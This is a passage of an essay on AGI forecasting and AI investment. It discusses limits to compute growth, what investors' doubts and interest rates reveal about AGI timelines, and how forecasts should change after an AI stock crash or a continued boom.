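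AI investment therefore can't keep growing at its present rate beyond the early 2030s, even if every sceptic converts, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. If AGI needs a million times more effective compute instead of a thousand, getting there would take seven years at constant growth rates. It would take about eight years if spending levels off at the railway share and then grows with the economy at 3% a year, or about ten if progress in algorithms also depends on computing.

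*Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't support the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Otherwise, repeating this decade's growth in training compute could take until about 2050. Investors who believe in AI as a business may be able to sustain the boom only so far, after which it would need either enormous profits or investors who believe in AGI. Few of the fund managers in Bank of America's surveys seem to believe in AGI, so many could still be converted.

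Growth in computing could also slow for reasons unrelated to investors. Developers have increased training compute partly by running training for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year, but would have grown only 3.2-fold if every run had lasted a year. Training runs would reach a year in about March 2029, and developers are unlikely to wait much longer than that for a model. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI computing will fall from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because there are too few of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, a shortage that converting more investors would not quickly fix.

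Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that existing trends in computing, investment, data and energy can continue until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not. Most forecasts don't include this possibility. Forecasters could simply add, say, a 25% chance that spending stops growing within two years. In the example where algorithms depend on computing, that chance adds at most about a year to the average date, but makes very late dates considerably more likely.

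### Is investors' doubt evidence that AGI is far away?

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that real interest rates (those left after inflation) should reveal whether markets expect AGI soon, because the prospect of great wealth or of extinction discourages saving. In the simplest version,

real interest rate = ρ + γg + m

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and m is the yearly chance that everyone dies. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish took the low long-term rates of the time as evidence that markets did not expect AGI in the coming decades.

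This argument is strongest against near-certainty that AGI will arrive soon. Suppose that ρ is 1%, γ is 1, m is zero and consumption normally grows by 2% a year, so the real interest rate is 3%. Suppose also that AGI might arrive in ten years and raise growth to 10%. The rate on a 30-year bond would be 8.3% if everyone were sure of this, 4.7% if they gave it a 50% chance, and 3.3% if they gave it a 10% chance. A bond's fixed payment is worth most to its owner if the boom doesn't happen, so the bond's price depends mostly on that possibility. The increase of 0.3 percentage points from a 10% chance would be easy to miss among the other things that move interest rates.

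Economists also disagree about whether AI pushes interest rates up or down, as the dispute over bond yields around model releases showed. If it can do either, a low rate is weak evidence about when advanced AI will arrive.

Sceptics' refusal to fund data centres is even weaker evidence, because many of them doubt the profits and have no opinion about the technology. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030. If widespread refusal to invest is 1.5 times as likely when AGI is further off as when it will arrive by 2030, observing it should lower the estimate to 31%. If most refusals come from lending rules and worries about debt, the ratio might be 1.1, and the estimate should fall only to 38%.

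The conversion hypothesis implies that some sceptical investors will change their minds later, which gives forecasters a reason to give less weight to investors' doubts. But forecasters who do so also have to give less weight to investors' enthusiasm. If late investors convert because others have made money, the size of the boom is weak evidence of how close AGI is.

Investors and forecasters moved in opposite directions in November 2026. METR published its report on 5 November, and the AI Futures Project announced its earlier dates on the 10th. The survey in which fund managers turned against AI spending ran from the 6th to the 12th. Both groups could be right, because AGI could arrive soon and data centre owners could still earn poor returns.

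Forecasters can also convert in waves. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects changes of mind after the METR report, including those of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. They had read the same report, and Patel had interviewed Christiano at length. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements, just as investors who copy one another may know very little as a group.

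### Should a crash change anyone's forecast?

A crash in AI shares could delay AGI by cutting off funding, and it could also signal that investors have learned something discouraging. The delay would depend on which companies ran out of money. Existing chips would keep working for several years, and even flat capital spending would keep adding to the total stock of computing for a while. If weaker companies failed, the leading developers could rent those companies' chips more cheaply.

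But the leading developers need investors too. In the spring, Anthropic's computing bill was reportedly heading for about $6 billion a quarter. The $81.3 billion from its stock-market listing would cover that for more than three years, or for less than two if the bill doubled every year. A developer that raised money just before a crash would be much better placed than one that had planned to raise it just after.

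To be consistent, a forecaster who would become more doubtful about AGI after a crash should become more confident if the boom continues. Suppose again that a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a crash within two years. If a crash would lower the estimate to 31%, then two years without one should raise it to about 44%.

How much to change the forecast after a crash depends on its cause. Internet traffic kept doubling every year after telecom investors lost their money, so that crash was almost no evidence about whether the technology worked. The same would be true if AI shares fell because interest rates rose or one heavily indebted cloud company failed. If shares fell because several new models in a row had barely improved on their predecessors, the forecast should change a great deal, but the forecaster could have discovered the slowdown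 by testing the models.
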